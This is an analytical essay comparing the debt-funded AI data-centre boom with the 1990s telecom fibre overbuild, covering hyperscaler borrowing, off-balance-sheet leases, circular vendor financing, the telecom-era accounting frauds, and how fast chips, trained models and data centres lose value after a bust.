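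Many of the borrowers that failed were local carriers, but the worst surplus of fibre was between cities. The suppliers' losses therefore reflect the whole telecom crash and would overstate the damage from the long-distance overbuild alone.

### Capacity swaps, fraud and the bankruptcies of 2002

Carriers also traded capacity with each other. Hogendorn found that many swaps were sensible because they let a carrier reach a new city without digging another trench. But carriers could also use swaps to make their accounts look better.

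Suppose two carriers sell each other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. Each reports a $100 million sale immediately, but treats the capacity it bought as an investment and charges only $5 million of the cost against that year's profit. Both report $95 million of extra profit, although neither has gained cash or customers.

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Qwest of fraudulently reporting more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, some of it from sales of network capacity.

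Global Crossing, which had also swapped capacity with other carriers, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom filed in July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. It had also borrowed to buy other companies, so its debts overstate what it spent on fibre. Most holders of WorldCom's own bonds eventually got back about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares.

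WorldCom's accounts were fraudulent. The company paid other phone companies to use their lines, an ordinary running cost, but recorded billions of dollars of these payments as investment. That spread the cost over many years and turned losses into profits. Investigators put the total misstatement at about $11 billion.

Lucent misreported its results too. The SEC accused it of manipulating $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, including $452 million for equipment that its distributors had not yet sold. But the $1.148 billion was only about 3% of the year's revenue.

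Fraud probably increased creditors' losses, because honest accounts would have led some of them to stop lending sooner. But it didn't create the glut, and lenders would have lost a great deal without the fraud. The carrier in the example above reports its results honestly and still can't pay its interest. So even if no AI company is falsifying its accounts as WorldCom did, that doesn't prove their lenders are safe.

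### How AI companies turned to debt

From 2015 to 2024, large technology companies involved in AI sold an average of $32 billion a year of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, according to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. In September and October 2025 alone, they sold $75 billion.

The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond sales, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to Stan's *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (2026).

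Even so, $305 billion is only about 41% of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta may spend on capex in 2026, and some of the bonds may replace older debts. The companies still pay for more than half of their capex with cash from existing businesses. The Bank of England predicted a similar split in December 2025, saying that large technology companies would raise about half of the money for AI infrastructure from outside, mostly as debt, according to Newswav.

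Other AI companies have borrowed heavily too. Sales of AI-related debt of all kinds reached $680 billion in the first ten months of 2026, five times the 2023 figure, according to a CNBC report that Thoelcke cites. The risk varies widely between borrowers.

Alphabet and Meta earn enough from their existing businesses to get through a shortage of AI customers, although their shareholders could lose a lot. Meta's free cash flow has turned negative because the company is building so much, not because its advertising business is failing.

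Oracle is in a weaker position. It spent $28.5 billion on capex in the three months to August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, which means its operations brought in about $23 billion. Oracle had $117.7 billion of long-term debt and paid $1.4 billion of interest in the quarter. It could easily afford that interest if it stopped building, but its contracts may require it to continue.

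The chip-rental company CoreWeave looks most like a fibre carrier. Thoelcke reports that it has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, so a 4.4% fall in the book value of its assets, about $91 billion, would wipe out its equity. Not all of the liabilities are loans, but CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips. A fall in demand would reduce both its income and the value of the chips that lenders could seize.

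Some of the money comes from private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. In spring 2026 worried investors were trying to withdraw their money, and Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR limited withdrawals from some of their funds, according to The New Arab. These limits spare a fund from selling its loans cheaply, but it still needs new money to finance more data centres.

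In the IMF blog article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn of a related danger because some of these funds have agreed to lend whenever a borrower asks. In a crisis, many borrowers would ask at once, just as the funds ran short of cash. The funds might then cut off other companies that needed credit more.

### Commitments that are not debt

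In July 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of liabilities that did not appear on their balance sheets. That was eight times as much as about four years earlier and more than the $1.35 trillion of debt they did report, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. A headline on *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) called this "the trick that toppled Enron", the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

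The comparison with Enron is wrong. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, rebuilt the total from the companies' published filings:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Leases that have not yet begun | 821.4 |
| Orders for equipment, construction and other things | 829.2 |
| Total that Nikkei called hidden debt | 1,650.7 |
| What the five companies had actually borrowed | 430.0 |

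The $1.35 trillion includes unpaid bills, taxes and everything else the companies owe, so it isn't all debt either. The companies disclose the commitments in the notes to their accounts, and under accounting rules most leases stay off the balance sheet until the tenant can use the building.

The total also adds up payments due over as long as 30 years. A company that promises rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years has promised $15 billion. At 6% interest, it would need only $9.7 billion today to make those payments, and a similar amount goes onto its balance sheet when the lease begins.

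Dina reports that Nikkei attributed about $420 billion of this off-balance-sheet "debt" to Meta. By Leung's reconstruction, the figure consists of future rent and orders that Meta has promised to pay for, not money it has borrowed. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta still has to pay for a building it has agreed to rent, and it can't refinance a lease as easily as a bond. A landlord who borrowed to build the data centre also depends on that rent.

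### Meta's Louisiana data centre

Nikkei linked $27 billion of Meta's total to a single data centre in Louisiana. The deal, which Meta announced in October 2025, shows how a company can control a data centre without putting the debt on its own balance sheet:

1. Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl set up a joint company to build and own the site. The funds took 80% of it and Meta kept 20%.
2. The owners agreed to pay about $27 billion for the buildings and for long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds to the investment firm PIMCO and others.
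3. Meta manages the construction and will rent the finished site. The first leases run for four years, and Meta can extend them.
4. The joint company uses the rent to pay its investors.
5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value, Meta must make up some of the difference, up to a limit.

The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Tunguz quotes, described the appeal of such deals from Meta's point of view: "The datacenter is under my control. But I don't own it". Debt typically makes up 70–90% of the funding. If the share is 80%, lenders would start to lose money if the site's value fell by more than 20%, unless the tenant covered the loss.

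In Louisiana, Meta has promised to cover at least part of the shortfall if it leaves and the site is worth less than a guaranteed amount. For example, if Meta had guaranteed $20 billion and left after eight years, when the site was worth only $12 billion, it would owe up to $8 billion, depending on the limit on its guarantee. The investors would lose money only if the shortfall was above that limit or Meta couldn't pay.

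So a failure in Louisiana would probably hurt Meta's shareholders first, even though another company issued the bonds. Lenders are better protected than they were in the fibre boom, when many new carriers had no profitable business to support their promises. The same structure would be far more dangerous with a weaker tenant, such as an AI company that loses money.

### Nvidia and Lucent

Nvidia's investments in its own customers have drawn comparisons to Lucent's loans. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Nvidia also owned about $3 billion of CoreWeave, which buys its chips.

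Storm describes a similar deal in which AMD, Nvidia's rival, gave OpenAI the right to buy 10% of AMD at a penny a share in order to win it as a customer. The deal resembles a large discount on AMD's chips that its shareholders pay for.

Tunguz compared Nvidia with Lucent in October 2025:

| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to customers | $8.1 billion, in loans | $110 billion, in investments |
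| As a share of a year's revenue | 24% | 67% |
| Cash from operations in a year | $0.3 billion | Over $50 billion |
| Years of that cash needed to cover the promises | 27 | About 2 |
| Two largest customers' share of revenue | 23% | 39% |

Nvidia had promised almost three times as much as Lucent relative to revenue, but less than a tenth as much relative to cash flow. Cash flow is the better guide to whether the supplier would survive. Nvidia could lose everything it had promised and recover in about two years, whereas Lucent's business brought in so little cash that it depended on its customers repaying their loans.

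The $110 billion also overstates how much Nvidia had at risk in 2025. Nvidia planned to pay OpenAI in ten stages of $10 billion as OpenAI built data centres. If only the first stage is counted, along with CoreWeave and Nvidia's smaller investments, the total falls to about $17 billion, or 10% of revenue. But Lucent's figure was also a commitment that customers had not fully used, so the fairest comparison is still between total commitments, which were 24% of revenue for Lucent and 67% for Nvidia.

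Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers, whereas Lucent lent money to its own. A start-up doesn't have to pay interest on shares, so Nvidia's money is less likely than a loan to push it into bankruptcy. But if the start-up does fail, its lenders get paid before Nvidia does.

Tunguz is reassured by the finances of Nvidia's best customers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $451 billion of cash from operations in 2024, whereas many of Lucent's customers were rapidly spending borrowed money. The difference is real, but OpenAI, unlike those four, needs Nvidia's money and is still making large losses.

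Lucent's history suggests that lost sales would hurt Nvidia more than lost investments. If OpenAI and CoreWeave ran out of money, Nvidia would lose their orders. It could also lose some orders from the cloud companies that build data centres for OpenAI.

### What the IMF means by wrong-way risk

The IMF reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which companies financed an AI firm that promised to buy from them in return. Vamvakidis and Wu put the total at about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, compared with $1.4 trillion in promised future spending. The AI firms themselves owe about $320 billion of that debt. According to Stan, hyperscalers were the leading investors, the AI firms were financially weaker than their backers, and a few AI firms held most of the money and made most of the promises.

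Even if all of the $950 billion went back to the suppliers, it would cover only about two-thirds of what the AI firms have promised to spend. The firms need at least $450 billion more from customers or other investors.

The IMF said in October 2026 that such deals carry "wrong-way risk", meaning that the investments "depreciate in value precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". Wrong-way risk is the risk that a bet loses money at the worst time, as when someone buys insurance against a bank's failure from that same bank.

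Suppose a cloud company invests $3 billion in an AI start-up, which promises to buy $14 billion of computing from it. The cloud company borrows to build a data centre for the start-up. If the start-up's customers leave, the cloud company loses most of its $3 billion and most of the expected $14 billion, but still has to repay its loan. Jason Wu of the IMF called this combination a "triple whammy". If the cloud company had invested the $3 billion in a supermarket chain instead, it would have lost only the orders.

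These deals can also make demand look stronger than it is. When a start-up signs a large contract with a supplier that owns a stake in it, the supplier's expected revenue rises, and the value of its stake may rise too. Both gains depend on the start-up's customers, so an investor who treats them as separate evidence of demand is double-counting.

In April 2026 the IMF still judged that the effect of circular deals on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed a fall in AI shares and debt among the three main dangers to financial markets. Part of its concern is that lenders have less room for losses. In its latest test of a severe downturn, banks holding 22% of the world's bank assets fell below the capital that regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. An AI crash during such a downturn would hit banks that were already weak, though the test was not a forecast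 of an AI crash. The IMF wants regulators to limit bank lending to AI companies and make banks hold more capital against those loans.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, warned that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It argues that AI has connected parts of the financial system that used to be largely separate. A pension fund may own a hyperscaler's bonds, shares in Nvidia and part of a private credit fund that lends to data centres, and these may all fall together. If nobody can see who holds the loans, investors may sell safe assets along with bad ones.

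The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That total adds leases, orders, guarantees and backup loans to existing debt, so it is an estimate of what the companies might have to pay, not what lenders might lose. The Bank also reported that repeated swings in expectations about AI profits had so far caused only limited spillover between markets, and that the British financial system had held up well.

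### Damodaran's contrast with the dot-com boom

In June 2026 Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said that the AI boom is funded by debt, whereas the dot-com boom was funded by equity. If he is right, lenders have more at risk in an AI crash than they had in 2000.

The contrast fits the internet start-ups of the 1990s but not the carriers. Companies that sold pet food or books online raised money mainly by selling shares, and when they failed their shareholders lost most of it. The carriers built the networks those start-ups used largely with money borrowed from banks, bondholders and their own suppliers. They are the more useful comparison because AI data centres are also physical infrastructure.

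Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez, in *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?*, offer some support for Damodaran. They find that large American companies, including technology companies, have considerably more debt relative to equity than in the late 1990s. But stock indexes put carriers such as WorldCom in a separate telecom sector, so the technology figures leave out the heaviest borrowers of the fibre boom. The debt-to-equity ratio also uses the value of equity in companies' accounts, which falls when a company buys back its own shares, so the ratio can rise without any new borrowing.

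Damodaran's description of AI fits the most recent financing better than the boom as a whole. Debt made up 68% of the financing in the deals that the IMF reviewed, but the four largest hyperscalers still pay for most of their building with cash from their other businesses. The finances of CoreWeave and, to a lesser degree, Oracle resemble those of telecom borrowers in 2001, while Alphabet could write off a year's spending on data centres and still repay its bonds.

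## What remains useful after a bust

A bankruptcy wipes out shares and loans, but the cables and computers remain. Their residual value is what they are worth to the next user after the original plan has failed. If it is high, a crash costs society much less than it costs investors. Chips lose their value far faster than fibre, so the reuse of the cables after the fibre bust offers less reassurance about AI data centres than some people take from it.

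### The consoling version of the fibre story

TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* (2026), a sponsored article, gives the usual account of the fibre bust. Creditors sold the failed carriers' networks for a fraction of their construction cost, and Level 3, one of the surviving carriers, bought many of them. Lighting fibre already in the ground cost far less than digging new trenches, so bandwidth stayed cheap for two decades, and the networks later carried Netflix, Zoom and cloud services.

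The economist Carlota Perez explains this pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She argues that a major technology first goes through an installation period, when speculators overbuild new infrastructure. After a crash, a deployment period begins, when the rest of the economy learns to use what they built. Her examples include Britain's canals and railways. The bubble ruins investors, but it pays for infrastructure that more careful ones would have built later or not at all.

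Perez studied technologies that went on to transform the economy, so her theory can't show that a new one will do the same. It is also little help in predicting which assets will remain useful after a crash, and that matters a great deal for AI.

Academic institutions and mobile phone companies later used some of the surplus fibre. The share of American academic institutions with a dark-fibre connection to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011, according to Communications of the ACM, and mobile phone companies bought dark fibre to connect their masts. But much of the old fibre was still unlit in 2011, when companies laid 19 million miles of new fibre, the most since 2000. A vice president at Level 3 said the new cable went to new places and new buildings that the old cable didn't reach.

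In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko writes that much of the fibre from around 2000 was probably never used, because better fibre came on the market. He adds that in some cases carriers pulled the better fibre through empty pipes they had buried for future use. This is his impression from conversations with people in the industry, and he asked other engineers on a mailing list for data.

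Their replies were mixed. One knew of a large city network that was abandoning its old fibre for cables with more and better strands. Another thought most of the old long-distance fibre was a standard type that should still work with WDM. A third suggested that fibre too poor for the fastest long-distance links would be fine within a city. Nobody supplied figures for even one large carrier.

The overbuild also gets credit for cheap bandwidth that WDM would have provided anyway. Suppose the long-distance fibre in place at the end of 1997 was full. By Odlyzko's estimates, WDM raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold over the next four years while demand grew fourfold, so the old fibre alone could have carried 25 times the demand of 2001. Even if demand had then doubled every year, the old fibre would have lasted until about the middle of 2006. Some routes would have run short sooner,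 but carriers could have added cable where they needed it.

The overbuild probably made bandwidth cheaper for a few years, because it left many carriers competing for the same customers. Customers gained at the carriers' expense. The lasting gain to society was smaller, and may have come more from the empty conduits than from the fibre.

### Why waiting costs so much

Even an asset that doesn't age loses value while it waits for customers, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. If a cable will be worth 100 when someone first needs it, its value today is

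100 ÷ (1 + annual return)^(years of waiting)

A cable laid in 1999 waited about eight years for Netflix to begin streaming video in 2007. At an 8% annual return, a cable that will sit unused for eight years is worth 54% as much today as one used immediately. If only half of such cable is ever used, the average falls to 27%.

A chip also loses value while it sits unused, because newer chips are better. If it loses 40% of its value each year, a chip that cost $100 will be worth about $22 after three years. Discounted at 8% a year, that $22 is worth about $17 today.

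| Years before anyone needs it | Value today of a cable that cost 100 | Value today of a chip that cost 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 | 17 |
| 8 | 54 | 1 |

The table slightly overstates how well cable holds its value, since better fibre made some old cable obsolete. Even so, if demand arrives three years late, a cable loses about a fifth of its value, while a chip loses more than four-fifths. Walsh (2026) makes the same contrast in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem*, describing the cables left by the dot-com crash as patient and passive infrastructure that eventually proved valuable.

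### What second-hand chips sell for

The assumption that a chip loses 40% a year is in line with the little evidence there is on resale prices. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips with what they had cost when new:

| | V100 (16GB) | A100 (40GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | May 2018 | May 2020 |
| Launch price | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Price in March 2026 | $60 | $1,900 |
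| Total fall | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Average fall a year | 48% | 27% |

The V100 lost nearly all its value during the largest AI computing boom so far. A bust would presumably make old chips even cheaper, because many owners would be selling at once.

The figures come from a few listings on eBay, and none of them covers a chip's first three years, when few were for sale. To fill the gap, Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which chips lose value slowly at first and then faster. The curve passes almost exactly through the points, which is easy with so few. It puts a V100 at about $715 six years after release, but the team had paid only $215 each for a batch at that age. Bulk buyers may get better prices than people on eBay.

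Prices also vary within a generation. The same study lists a used 80GB A100 at $5,800, three times the price of the 40GB version, so the 84.2% fall doesn't apply to every A100. Better evidence may come from the market for used H100s and A100s that opened in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026).

### What old chips can still do

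To test whether old chips are still useful, Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100 chips and ran language models on it for a year. Building the same cluster in March 2026 would have cost about $22,000. Only one chip failed. The team had tested the chips first and removed the weak ones, but the result suggests that AI chips can work for much longer than companies want to keep them.

What ends their working life is usually the electricity bill. The table shows the cost of producing a million tokens, including the purchase price spread over three years and electricity at US prices:

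| Cents per million tokens | Small model (8 billion parameters) | Larger model (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Used V100s | 0.17 | 26, including 20 for electricity |
| Used A100s (80GB) | About 1 | 7 |
| New B200s | About 1 | 18, including about 1 for electricity |

The cheapest chips for the small model were eight years old. On the larger model, V100s used so much electricity that they cost more than new chips, even though they were almost free to buy. Used A100s did best, though the comparison favours them somewhat because the B200 price covers the whole server and the A100 price covers only the chips. The leading AI models are also much larger than either of these. So a bust could leave plenty of cheap computing for simple work, but old chips would not replace new ones for every task.

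The oldest chips earn little rent. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a constantly updated list, showed lowest advertised prices of 5.3 cents an hour for a V100 and 13 cents for an A100. A V100 rented all year at 5.3 cents an hour brings in $464. It draws up to 300 watts, so its electricity could cost $263 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving about $200 for the server, cooling and staff.

The lowest advertised price can be far below what most customers pay. GPUTable also listed an H100 at 15.8 cents an hour, while the transactions that EconoTimes reported in October averaged $2.74, about 17 times as much. Typical rents for V100s and A100s are probably higher than their lowest advertised prices too.

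Newer chips still rented for high prices at the end of 2026. The rent for a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months by one index, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese news brief. The brief also reports that cloud companies recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. At the $75,000 per B200 that Cao and colleagues use, recovering the cost would take nearly a year of constant rental at $8.92 an hour, before running costs.

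Other reports from the same weeks describe a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

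A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. This has freed some chips for other customers. According to CFi.CN, regulation caused a small, one-off fall in the price of renting chips at short notice, but prices were otherwise steady. It is too early to tell whether this surplus will spread.

The high rents may not last in any case. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. A company that rents chips to sell tokens may be able to make up the difference by producing more tokens per chip. If it can't, it will eventually stop renting, and the chips will be worth less to their owners.

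### The dispute over useful lives

A company has to choose a useful life for its chips, the number of years over which it spreads their cost in its accounts. Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave use six years for servers, and Meta uses five and a half. Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers to five years in 2025 because AI was progressing quickly.

The number of years a company expects its chips to last has a large effect on its reported profit. A company with $60 billion of chips charges $10 billion a year against profit if it assumes they last six years, and $20 billion if it assumes three. If it earned $30 billion before this charge, it reports a profit of $20 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second. Its cash is the same in both cases. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were assuming unrealistically long lives, and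 that they would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

Companies reply that old chips stay in use, because an owner can train new models on the latest chips and move older ones to easier work, such as answering simple questions. Rental prices partly support this claim. The H100 came out in 2022 and still rented for about $24,000 a year in October 2026, so it did not become worthless after three years.

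But a chip can stay in use for six years and still lose most of its value in the first three. Economic depreciation is the rate at which an asset's market or rental value falls, which can differ from the rate used in a company's accounts. A company that depreciates a chip evenly over six years records it at 50% of its cost after three. At the A100's average rate of decline, it would be worth 39%, and at the V100's, 14%. If chips lose value slowly at first, as Cao and colleagues' curves imply, they would be worth much more than that after three years, but the team had no prices for chips that young.

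The resale evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A six-year schedule would already have written a V100 down to nothing by 2024, so the evidence doesn't prove the companies wrong. The bigger risk for investors is that the companies assume a steady decline in their accounts, while a bust could cut the value of chips of every age within a few months.

### Trained models lose value even faster

AI companies also spend heavily on training models, and a trained model is worth even less to a later owner than an old chip. The best evidence comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, in which Zhang and colleagues tracked models on the OpenRouter marketplace.

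The study reconstructed weekly sales from 437 archived copies of the marketplace's web pages, dating from November 2023 to October 2026, and from later data from the site itself. It calculated each model version's revenue by multiplying the tokens processed by the version's price, and compared the versions' abilities using independent test scores.

A released version of an AI model never changes, so it can't wear out, and any loss of revenue share must come from competition or changing tastes. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 versions that ranked in the top tenth for ability at release, from their fourth week on sale until about a year later. On average, a version's revenue share fell by about 7% a week.

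| Asset | Value lost in a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | 96% (range 91–97%) | Falling share of revenue |
| The know-how and data a developer carries into its next model | 39–50% | How quickly rivals close a developer's lead |
| Servers and chips | 24–28% | Companies' own useful lives of five to six years |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the depreciation rates in the last row by dividing 1.65 by the useful lives, in years, that companies use in their accounts, a method American statisticians use for equipment. They didn't measure how fast hardware loses value, so the rates can't be used to settle the dispute over useful lives. If the companies' figures are too long, the rates are too low.

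Companies also keep models available long after most customers have left. A typical version stays on sale for 16 months, but its developer announces its retirement after about 11. By then it has only 2.5% of its peak share and has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue. An accountant who spread the model's cost evenly over 16 months would therefore recognise the loss too late, and the same could be true of chips.

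OpenRouter's fast growth made up for most of the market share that leading model versions lost. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest AI developers' sales, a leading version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78% in a year. If a bust stopped the market from growing, a model's revenue would fall as fast as its share.

AI models lose value mostly because rivals release better ones. If a bust cut off the money for new models, the existing ones would stay competitive for longer. Chips would too, if Nvidia slowed its releases. Customers would benefit from the old models, but competition might keep the companies that own them from earning much.

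### The parts of an AI data centre

A data centre also contains things that last for decades. McKinsey estimated in 2025 that computing equipment would take about 60% of spending on AI data centres up to 2030. Power and cooling, including some new power plants and transmission lines, would take 25%, and land and buildings would take 15%.

The table applies these shares to a $100 billion data centre left idle for three years. It assumes that a third of the power and cooling money went on cooling, that chips lose 40% of their value each year, and that everything else loses value evenly over its typical lifespan.

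| Part | Cost ($bn) | Life | Value after three years ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | 60 | 5–6 years in the accounts | 13 |
| Power connection and electrical equipment | 17 | About 30 years | 15 |
| Cooling | 8 | About 15 years | 6 |
| Land and building | 15 | About 30 years | 14 |
| Total | 100 | | 48 |

Most of the loss is on the chips. Nearly all the money spent on a fibre route went into long-lasting parts, and in the earlier example of a 420-strand cable, the trench made up 96% of the cost. AI's closest equivalents to the empty pipes that carriers reused are the power connection and the building, which make up only about a third of the spending.

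Bringing an old data centre back into use would also cost a new owner far more than lighting dark fibre cost a carrier. The carrier needed only transmitters and some shared equipment, but the data centre's owner would have to replace its obsolete chips, perhaps for another $60 billion. Reusing the site would save at most 40% of the cost of starting again.

Reusing an old data centre might save less money if the building doesn't suit new chips. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, whereas an ordinary server rack draws perhaps 10 kilowatts and can be cooled with air. If later racks need still more power, the owner may have to replace the cooling and much of the wiring.

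The power connection is more likely to hold its value. In parts of West London, housing developers are waiting until the 2030s for a connection, so one from a failed data centre would be useful to many people there. In a remote area where only data centres wanted the power, a connection could be nearly worthless after a bust. A data centre's location may therefore affect its residual value more than the quality of the building.

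In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects that a crash could resemble the fibre bust, with huge losses for investors but cheap assets that utilities and infrastructure funds could use to power the next phase of growth. These buyers have good reason to want power equipment and buildings, which can bring in a steady income for decades, but much less reason to want used chips.

But a buyer gets a bargain only if the owner has to sell. Alphabet could leave a data centre half empty for years without running out of money. Heavily indebted chip-rental companies such as CoreWeave are more likely to be forced to sell, but chips make up much of what their lenders could seize. The hyperscalers may therefore keep the best sites, leaving bargains mostly in equipment that is quickly going out of date.

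A low price also would not by itself reduce the loss to society. If a fund pays $10 billion for a site worth $35 billion, it gains $25 billion at the expense of the previous owner or its lenders. Society benefits because the site goes back into use, and that benefit would be the same if the fund had paid $35 billion. A quick sale still helps, because an idle data centre loses value every year.

### What Reality Labs left behind

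Meta's metaverse spending left little that another company could buy and use. Horizon Worlds is software for meeting other people, so it is worth very little without users. Staff from the game studios Meta closed can take their skills to other employers, but nobody can buy a disbanded team years later the way Level 3 bought idle fibre.

Smart glasses are the most valuable result of Reality Labs' work so far. The division also developed small displays, lenses and sensors. In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses with a display in one lens for $799, along with a wristband that controls them by detecting the wearer's muscle signals. Some of this research may help with the light VR glasses due in 2027.

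To earn an 8% return on the $83.6 billion that Reality Labs lost from 2020 to 2025, Meta would need a profit of about $6.7 billion a year from what the division produced. If it made $100 on each pair of glasses after all its costs, it would need to sell 67 million pairs a year. The division is still far from that, as it lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The $83.6 billion includes money that Meta spent on developing the glasses, so they are not purely something the metaverse left behind. Anyone who counts the full sum as the cost of the metaverse should count the glasses as part of what the money bought.

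It is hard to say how much the work on virtual worlds helped Meta's smart glasses. Displays, hand tracking and small sensors are useful for both. But the Ray-Ban glasses that first sold well had no display. They needed a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant in a frame people were willing to wear, and Meta could probably have developed most of that without building a metaverse.
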